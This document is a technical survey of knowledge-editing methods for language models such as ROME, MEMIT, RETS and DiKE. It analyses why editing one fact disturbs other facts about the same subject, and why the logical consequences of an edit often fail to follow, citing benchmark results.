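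## Why does editing one fact disturb others about the same subject?

Editing one fact about a subject often changes a model's answers to other questions about that subject. For example, Liu and colleagues used the editing method ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Chinese". The edit also changed the model's completion of "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" from "FC Barcelona" to "Shanghai Shenhua", a Chinese football team.

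### Why does the edit reach every question?

When the edited model processes the prompt about Messi's language, three things happen:

1. The early layers process "Lionel Messi" and produce the key k at "Messi".
2. The edited MLP outputs the new value v instead of Wk, which shifts the state at "Messi" by v − Wk.
3. Later positions read the shifted state, and the model answers "Chinese".

If the prompt continues with "plays for the club called" instead, the first two steps are exactly the same because of the causal mask. The relation can limit the damage only in the third step, if the shift doesn't affect later attention heads and MLPs when the question is about a club.

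Putting the relation before the subject's name does little to protect the subject's other facts from an edit. The relation can affect the key, but ROME averages the key over random openings, so the edit works in many contexts.

Both accounts of recall therefore predict that the shift reaches every question, and either can explain the wrong club. "Shanghai Shenhua" is a plausible answer for a Chinese footballer, so the edit may have changed the identity that later lookups use. Enrichment can also explain it, if the shift contains a general "China" feature that the heads responsible for clubs read.

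### How often do other answers change?

Relation specificity measures how far an edit to one fact leaves the subject's other facts unchanged. To test it, Liu and colleagues sorted the subjects in CounterFact into people, places, organizations and products. They wrote prompts for each group using relations that do not occur in CounterFact, and recorded the unedited model's top prediction for each prompt. An answer counts as preserved if, after the edit,

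P(old answer | s, r′) > P(new attribute | s, r′)

Here s is the edited subject and r′ is the unrelated relation. Unedited models always score 100%, because the old answer is defined as their own top prediction, whether or not it is true.

With ROME, the score fell to 41.1% in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2 7B. The damage may be greater than these scores indicate. In the Messi example, the test compares "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese", so the model could pass even though its top answer is now "Shanghai Shenhua".

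Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, found even lower scores when they used true answers instead of the model's own predictions. They used GPT-4 to filter out questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change, such as a person's birthplace after an edit to their citizenship. Unedited GPT-J preferred the true answer to the new attribute on 79.7% of the remaining questions. After a ROME edit, it did so on only 11.9%, and the new attribute had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the true answer. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York".

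The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues started from the model's top predictions. In the second study, unedited GPT-J assigned the true answers an average probability of only 8.8%, so other answers could more easily become more probable than the true ones.

### Moving the edit to the end of the relation

Liu and colleagues designed an editing method called RETS to reduce this leakage. It takes the key from the last relation token, which is in the final position, where the key can reflect both subject and relation. It also edits a later MLP (layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL).

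Because keys at this position are similar for different subjects, RETS adds a subject constraint to keep an edit to Messi's language from changing other people's. The researchers collected the keys for 20,000 CounterFact prompts and chose the weight change that least disturbs the MLP's outputs for those keys. This replaces C in ROME's formula with C + KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the collected keys.

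The table shows how often the new attribute won on paraphrases, and how often the old answer won for other subjects and for other relations of the edited subject.

| Model | Method | Paraphrases | Other subjects preserved | Other relations preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS without constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
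| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-J | RETS without constraint | 82.0% | 23.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

RETS raises relation specificity by 30 to 37 percentage points, but lowers success on paraphrases by 19 to 25 points and the score for other subjects by 5 to 14. Without the constraint, the damage mostly moves from the subject's other facts to other subjects, as we would expect from the keys at the two positions.

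One drawback of the constraint is that it made GPT-J's generated text less varied. A measure of this variety fell from 620.5 with ROME to 542.4 with RETS, but was 618.1 when RETS was used without the constraint. The constraint may also look more effective in the test than it would on new data, because its prompts came from the same dataset.

RETS may improve relation specificity partly because its edits are narrower. An edit that affects only one exact wording cannot disturb much else. For example, MEND, which trains a separate network to produce edits, scored 99.2% on relation specificity in GPT-J but only 51.2% on paraphrases.

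The similarity of the keys explains the trade-off under either account, although Liu and colleagues present RETS as support for their relation-focused view of recall.

### Is the shared state to blame, or the size of the edit?

ROME's search for the new value might also cause leakage by producing a vector so large that it outweighs everything else in the subject's state.

The two explanations fit together because the damage depends on both the overlap between the attributes and the size of the edit. Suppose Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, and the readout for workplaces also picks up 20% of what the state holds about birthplaces. An edit that writes Chicago as Jack's birthplace with a strength of 1 gives Chicago a score of 0.2 as his workplace, below New York's 1. With a strength of 10, Chicago scores 2 and replaces New York as the answer.

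Edits tend to be too strong. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) finds that models edited with two later methods, AlphaEdit and EMMET, give the new facts average probabilities of 98% to 99%, far higher than an unedited model usually gives the facts it recalls.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* that ROME edits to GPT-J raised the new attribute's average probability on other questions about the same subject from 0.6% to 54%. When they asked the edited question about a different subject, the figure was only 2.5%. The size of the edit alone doesn't explain this contrast, so the edit must also be tied to the subject, as its key implies.

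They then tried a gentler way to choose the value. They gave the unedited model the new fact in its prompt, and searched for a value that made the edited model's subject state and predictions resemble those of the prompted model. The new attribute's probability on other questions about the subject fell from 54% to 10%. But the correct answer was more probable than the new attribute on only 28% of these questions, compared with 7% for ordinary ROME and 80% for the unedited model. Choosing the value this way therefore removes much of the repetition of the new attribute, but doesn't restore most of the old answers.

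Limiting the size of the weight change was less promising. In finetuning, limits loose enough for the edit to work on paraphrases also allowed a lot of leakage. In experiments with MEMIT, an extension of ROME for making many edits at once, training on other facts about the subject reduced leakage, but training on paraphrases of the new fact did not.

### Can an edit at the subject spare its other facts?

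If the position of the edit were the whole problem, no edit at the last subject token could do much better than ROME. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, tested a method, DiKE, that stays at this position. They trained a small network to split a subject's state into a part related to the fact being edited and a part that supports the subject's other facts. DiKE changes the first part and tries to hold the second constant:

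Ŵ = W + (AᵀA + I)⁻¹D

D is the weight change from MEMIT's formula, I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and A is the matrix that reads the unrelated part from the subject's state. The edit keeps its full strength in directions that A does not read. If A reads a direction with a strength of 3, the edit shrinks there to 1/(1 + 3²), or a tenth, of its full strength.

The table gives the scores on other facts about the edited subjects.

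| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | DiKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 65.8% | 49.5% | 49.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-J | 87.6% | 50.3% | 59.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 53.0% | 61.5% | 70.6% |

DiKE avoided about a third of the damage ROME caused in GPT-2 XL and more than half in the other two models. Unlike with RETS, the success rate on paraphrases stayed high, at about 96% in GPT-J and Llama 3. How much an edit disturbs other facts about the subject therefore depends on the method as well as the position edited.

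These results and a pattern in ROME's errors fit the idea that a subject's attributes lie along partly separate directions. In GPT-J, ROME's edits lowered the score by 44 points when the edited and tested relations were most similar, such as a country's head of state and its capital, and by 33 points when they were least similar, such as a person's child and an award they won. Llama 3 showed the same trend, but GPT-2 XL and edits made with MEMIT did not.

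Partly separate directions for different facts are consistent with both accounts. Later MLPs could respond to some directions of an identity vector when the question is about a capital and to others when it is about a head of state. An edit could then change one answer and leave the other unchanged, even if the vector contained neither answer.

### Does attention fix on the edited subject?

Wang and colleagues found that after an edit, attention heads at the final position often attend to the subject much more strongly, even when the question is about something else. They call this attention drift. To measure it, they compared each head's attention weights before and after the edit and added up the differences across heads in the middle and upper layers.

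In GPT-J, attention drift predicts leakage into other questions about the edited subject better than the size of the edit does. On those questions, attention drift had a correlation of 0.62 with the probability of the new attribute, compared with 0.31 for both the length of the subject's edited state and the distance the edit had moved it.

A correlation cannot show that drift causes the leakage, so the researchers also ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. They tested it on other questions about the edited subject, and on questions about a different subject that followed a sentence stating the edit. Restoring the weights reduced the new attribute's probability by 54% in one test and 90% in the other. Restoring only the attention from the final position to the last subject token had a similar effect.

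Their remedy adds a penalty to ROME's search for the new value when an attention head attends to the subject more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. The table shows how often the true answer ranked above the new attribute on other questions about the subject.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | ROME with attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7% | 29.4% | 47.7% |
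| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.8% | 15.1% | 34.9% |

The penalty recovers only about a quarter of the loss. In GPT-J, it also lowers the new attribute's average probability on paraphrases from 77% to 54%. The penalty limits how strongly heads attend to the subject, but the state they read there is still altered. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may also erase or obscure the subject's other attributes.

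ROME may cause drift because its search favors any change that makes the new answer more likely, including changes that draw the model's attention to the subject. A test in GPT-2 XL prevented the search from using the attention weights to improve the result. Of 100 edits, about half still gave the new answer a probability above 95%, but many of the others gave it a very low one. Facts that were hard to edit this way tended to show more drift under ordinary ROME, with a correlation of 0.75.

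*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) goes further and argues that excess attention is the main reason ROME and MEMIT edits work. A single sparse mask on the model's weights, trained on a small set of edits, reversed more than 80% of those edits and 70% of edits it was not trained on. The original facts must therefore have survived in some form. A subject's other facts, such as Messi's club, may also have survived, but the mask results concern the facts each edit targeted.

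Attention drift and the shared subject state are compatible explanations. The edit changes the state at "Messi", and drift makes later positions rely more heavily on that state for every question about him.

### What happens when an editor changes several facts about one subject?

If every edit to a subject uses the same key, several edits to that subject should interfere with one another. Suppose an editor wants the key k to return v₁ for Messi's new language and v₂ for his new club. One matrix can return only one output for k. If the editor minimizes

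‖Ŵk − v₁‖² + ‖Ŵk − v₂‖²

and ignores other constraints, the best output is the average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, which matches neither target. If the editor makes the changes one after the other, the second edit alters the output on which the first depends.

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) introduces a dataset to test this, with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts about each. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when the edits shared a subject than when each had a different one. In a sequence of edits, the first was less likely to persist if the last was about the same subject. Finetuning, MEND and knowledge neuron editing were much less sensitive to shared subjects, but they were also less effective to begin with.

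Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to make two edits to one subject in GPT-J. The two keys had a similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the two edits had different subjects. This fits the explanation but does not show that the similar keys caused the drop, because two facts about one person can also be related in other ways.

MEMIT-Merge provides a better test because it optimizes all the edits to a subject together, so that one output can serve them all. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that this resolves the conflict between edits, which suggests that much of the interference came from assigning different values to the same key. The result also shows that the output at a subject can support several new attributes at once, as enrichment requires. However, the edits did not carry over when the question came with instructions.

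### Do newer methods leak less?

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined what changes inside GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B when an edit succeeds. They calculated how much each attention and MLP output c raised or lowered the log-probability of an answer y at the final position:

contribution = log P(y | h + c) − log P(y | h)

Here h is the hidden state before the model adds c. The effect of an edit on each component is the component's contribution after the edit minus its contribution before. With ROME, MEMIT, finetuning and a method that places the new fact in the prompt, attention in the middle and later layers promoted the new answer most. In the middle layers, attention and MLPs both suppressed the old answer. So even when ROME changes an MLP at the subject, the new answer reaches the final position mainly through attention, which is consistent with attention drift.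 But these results come from measuring direct contributions, not from interventions.

Cao and colleagues used this pattern to design MEGA, which adjusts hidden states in the middle and later layers without changing the weights. It builds on SAKE, an earlier method that adjusts only the last layer. The table gives their results for 120 edits to facts about well-known subjects.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: edit succeeds | GPT-2 XL: relation specificity | Llama-2 7B: edit succeeds | Llama-2 7B: relation specificity |
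|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 30% | 52% | 48% | 53% |
| ROME | 96% | 27% | 99% | 53% |
| MEMIT | 55% | 38% | 98% | 41% |
| New fact in the prompt | 96% | 39% | 93% | 86% |
| SAKE | 45% | 38% | 47% | 48% |
| MEGA | 80% | 32% | 82% | 33% |

MEGA does not solve the problem. Although it acts on later layers than ROME, its relation specificity is only slightly higher in GPT-2 XL and is much lower in Llama-2. It intervenes only when a detector classifies the prompt as close enough to the edited fact, and another question about the same subject may also meet that threshold. The study gives no scores for the unedited models, so some of the errors may have existed before the edits.

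Placing the new fact in the prompt worked best in Llama-2, with a relation specificity of 86%. That model can therefore use a new fact about a subject and still answer most other questions about it correctly. But the method almost always failed when the question used another name for the subject.

Results for other recent editors are mixed. On 100 edits to facts about popular subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports a relation specificity of 60% for AlphaEdit, which restricts the weight change to protect unrelated knowledge. The study's own method scored 50% and MEMIT scored 22%. But in DiKE's tests, AlphaEdit preserved less than MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

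Another way to test the role of word order is to edit models without a causal mask. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden words and can use words on both sides of the subject, so a relation that comes after the subject can still affect the subject's key. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports relation specificity of 51% to 73% in these models, compared with 41% to 65% in GPT-style ones. The difference is in the direction we would expect if the causal mask contributes to leakage, but the ranges overlap. The scores also cover only edits that passed an initial check, so each model was scored on a different set of facts.

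## Do the logical consequences of an edit follow?

An edit can also change too little. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also give new answers about the league he plays in and the country where he lives. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these implied changes ripple effects and built the RippleEdits benchmark to test for them.

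### Six tests for one edit

RippleEdits takes its facts from Wikidata and has six kinds of test. For Messi's move, they could look like this:

| Test | Example question | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country does Messi live in? | Changes to the United States |
| Compositionality I | Which league does Messi's team play in? | Changes to Major League Soccer |
| Compositionality II | Which team does Antonela Roccuzzo's husband play for? | Changes to Inter Miami |
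| Subject aliasing | Which team does Leo Messi play for? | Changes to Inter Miami |
| Preservation | Which other awards has Messi won? (after an edit that adds an award) | Stays the same |
| Relation specificity | Who is Messi's mother? | Stays the same |

In compositionality I, the edited fact is the first step in a chain from Messi to his team to its league. In compositionality II, the edited fact is the last step, and the question refers to Messi without naming him.

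Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models including GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and GPT-NeoX 20B. They counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts. Average scores over the six tests ranged from 38% to 66%. Subject aliasing, where no score fell below 86.8%, raised these averages, and results on some other tests were weaker. The table shows results for four of the tests on GPT-2 XL.

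| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

Edits to facts about popular subjects scored lower on logical generalization. With ROME in GPT-J, the score was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit to a popular subject requires changing more related facts.

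Their simplest method did best. It leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On average, it beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. Models can therefore often work out the consequences of a new fact when they read it. This may be because the prompt then contains the name "Inter Miami", so the model can process the team as a subject and later positions can read its league from there. But GPT-3 scored only 31% to 69% on logical generalization with this method, partly because it often declined to answer.

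### Do newer editors do better?

*SUIT*, the 2025 editing method from the previous section, removes the part of the key that many subjects share. It then changes the subject's hidden state along only two directions, chosen to raise the new attribute's score and lower the old one's. The table compares *SUIT* with two other methods on 100 edits to facts about popular subjects.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing |
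|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19% | 26% | 0% | 13% |
| AlphaEdit | 21% | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| SUIT | 26% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

MEMIT's low score on aliases suggests that many of its edits were weak. Weak edits cannot explain the results for AlphaEdit and SUIT, which always passed the alias test but rarely changed the facts that follow logically from the edit.

Giving an editing method the implied facts as well helps only to a limited extent. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave every method related facts to edit alongside the main one. On 839 edits to GPT-J, ROME scored 53% on logical generalization and AlphaEdit scored 60%. The researchers' own method, JNO, which plans the new values for all these facts together, scored 67%.

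### Does the old answer survive?

A low score doesn't mean the model kept its old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The model gave the old answer in 21% to 27% of them. In 31% to 45%, it avoided answering, for example by writing "unknown". In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

These figures probably understate how often a model keeps the old version of an implied fact. The failures came from the whole benchmark, which includes tests where the old answer is correct, and a model can't fail those by giving the old answer. Still, many edits seem to disturb the implied fact without replacing it correctly.

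### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which related facts will change. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, they calculate

similarity = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

Here q is a question and a is its answer. The gradient ∇P measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the answer's probability. If two facts have similar gradients, a weight change that affects one should also affect the other.

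They tested this similarity measure with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. Its correlation with success on implied facts reached 0.85. For facts that should stay the same, the measure did not correlate significantly with the change in the answer's probability. The results for implied facts fell into two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if the measure predicts little within each one.

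A simplified case connects the measure to the two accounts of recall. Consider only the MLP matrix that ROME edits, and only the last subject token. The gradient is then g kᵀ, where k is the key and g is the direction in which changing the MLP's output would raise the answer's probability fastest. The similarity becomes

cos(kₓ, kᵧ) × cos(gₓ, gᵧ)

If both questions open with "Lionel Messi", the keys are identical and the first factor is 1. The result then depends on whether the same change to the output helps the model answer both questions. If the model reads Messi's team and league from separate blocks of coordinates, the two output changes are perpendicular and the similarity is zero. An edit to the team would then leave the league unchanged.

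Qin and colleagues also studied three kinds of failure, using an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen:

- Negation: the model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements have very similar gradients, so their answers change together.
- Over-ripple errors: when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model answers "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For the language question, "Syria" has a higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than "Arabic" does.
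- Cross-lingual transfer: an edit made in English often fails in Chinese, or the reverse. In Baichuan, a bilingual model, the similarities between the two languages were mostly close to zero.

Qin and colleagues conclude that low similarity is associated with failure in all three cases, but their negation results show the opposite. Similarity helps predict whether two answers will change together, and changing together counts as success for some questions and failure for others.

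Over-ripple errors also fit the attention drift described in the previous section, because later positions may rely too heavily on the new attribute. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) describes a two-step question where one attention head extracted the answer to the second step before the edit. After the edit, the same head extracted "China", which the edit had introduced.

### Questions that do not name the subject

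Compositionality II is a particular problem for edits at the subject's name, because the question doesn't contain that name. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

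They applied vocabulary projection to the final position in unedited GPT-J. In two-step questions, the unnamed subject, such as Spain, was most prominent at layers 15 to 17, and the answer at layers 21 to 24. When the question named the subject, the subject had no such peak before the answer. Editors usually change layers 4 to 9. "Spain" emerges at the final position only after those layers, so the model can still retrieve "Madrid" in later ones.

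To test whether the unnamed subject affects the answer, the researchers lowered its score in the hidden state at the final position. Doing so around layers 17 to 19 reduced the final probability of the answer, while lowering the score of an irrelevant word had no significant effect. They then did the same to the outputs of individual MLPs and concluded that deep MLPs retrieve the answer. This second result is weaker evidence because they measured the answer's probability in the same MLP output they had altered. The model's vectors for "Spain" and "Madrid" may be similar enough that lowering one score directly lowers the other, and the test with an irrelevant word does not control for that.

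*CaKE* (2025) gives the same explanation for failed edits, and finds that ROME does worse when the edited fact is the second step of a question than when it is the first. The scores of zero on compositionality II in the SUIT comparison fit this pattern. But in Cohen and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored almost the same on the two kinds of composition, so the order of the steps cannot explain every failure.

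*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) found that models use additional components for multi-step questions that they don't use for direct ones. In one example, GPT-2 Large had to get from the video game *Crysis 2* to its developer, Crytek, and then to the answer "English". The components active only for the multi-step question were concentrated in the middle and late layers. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions about the edited facts, but only 12.5% of multi-step ones.

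When the researchers instead trained only the components used for the multi-step question, accuracy on such questions rose to 49%, compared with 26% for similar training throughout the model. However, they used the multi-step question to identify those components, so someone editing a model would need to know in advance which consequences matter. *ACE* (2025) also argues for editing deeper layers, along with the layers that activate them.

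Together, these studies support the view that a model retrieves facts at later positions when it has to infer the subject. They don't show that the model does the same for "Beats Music is owned by", where the prompt names the subject and the early MLPs can add attributes to the subject's state.

### Which pattern would separate the accounts?

An edit that changes Messi's team but not his league is compatible with both enrichment and query-dependent retrieval. Under enrichment, the model writes each attribute separately, so changing the team leaves his old league and country in place. Under query-dependent retrieval, the edit might affect only the neurons that respond to Messi together with "plays for", while other neurons supply his league.

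A more informative test would check which answers change together. Researchers could edit the teams of many footballers at the last subject token, then ask about their leagues, countries of residence, birthplaces and native languages. Every question should begin with the player's name, so that the relation cannot affect the state at that token.

On the strong enrichment account, an answer should change only to the extent that its relation is read from the same part of the state as "plays for". The same relations should be affected for most players, whether or not logic requires the change. On the strong query-dependent account, the edit alters the identity that every lookup uses. Messi's state might then resemble that of another Inter Miami player. His league would change correctly, but his birthplace and native language might also change to the other player's.

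The second pattern would not be conclusive, because an edit could also write a set of another player's attributes into Messi's state. Researchers would need to check whether attention delivers those attributes to the final position or whether later MLPs produce them there.

Existing results cover parts of this test. In the DiKE study, Zhang and colleagues found that finetuning and MEND damaged a subject's other facts more when their relations were more similar to the edited one, in all three models. In GPT-J, for example, finetuning lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points in the least similar group, 23 in the middle group and 29 in the most similar group. This is consistent with similar relations having overlapping readouts. But none of these facts should have changed, so the results cannot show whether logical implication matters. The groups also seem to contain different kinds of subjects,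 since the examples of similar relations are about countries and the examples of dissimilar ones are about people.

In Huang and colleagues' 2026 study of JNO, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly across five editing methods in GPT-J, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. The methods in the study's main comparison received the implied facts as edits, so the 62.5% probably does not measure consequences that the models worked out themselves. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that an edit alters the subject's whole identity.

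The study also compared each fact's key with the edited fact's key. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when the two keys were more similar. For facts that should change, success was highest at moderate similarity and could fall when the keys were very close but the required answers differed. We would expect this from a linear memory, which cannot return different values for the same key. The result does not show whether those values are attributes or parts of an identity.

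*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the states at the last subject token for pairs of facts, using three models and five editing methods. The more similar the states were, the more an edit to one fact shifted the model's output for the other, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. We would expect something like this from the edit formula, because it gives similar shifts to subjects with similar keys.

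Baser and colleagues measured the size of each shift, not whether the new answer was correct. Their measure also cannot distinguish relations when the prompts begin with the same subject, because the states it compares are identical. None of these studies keeps the subject fixed and compares implied facts with independent ones whose relations are equally similar to the edited relation.
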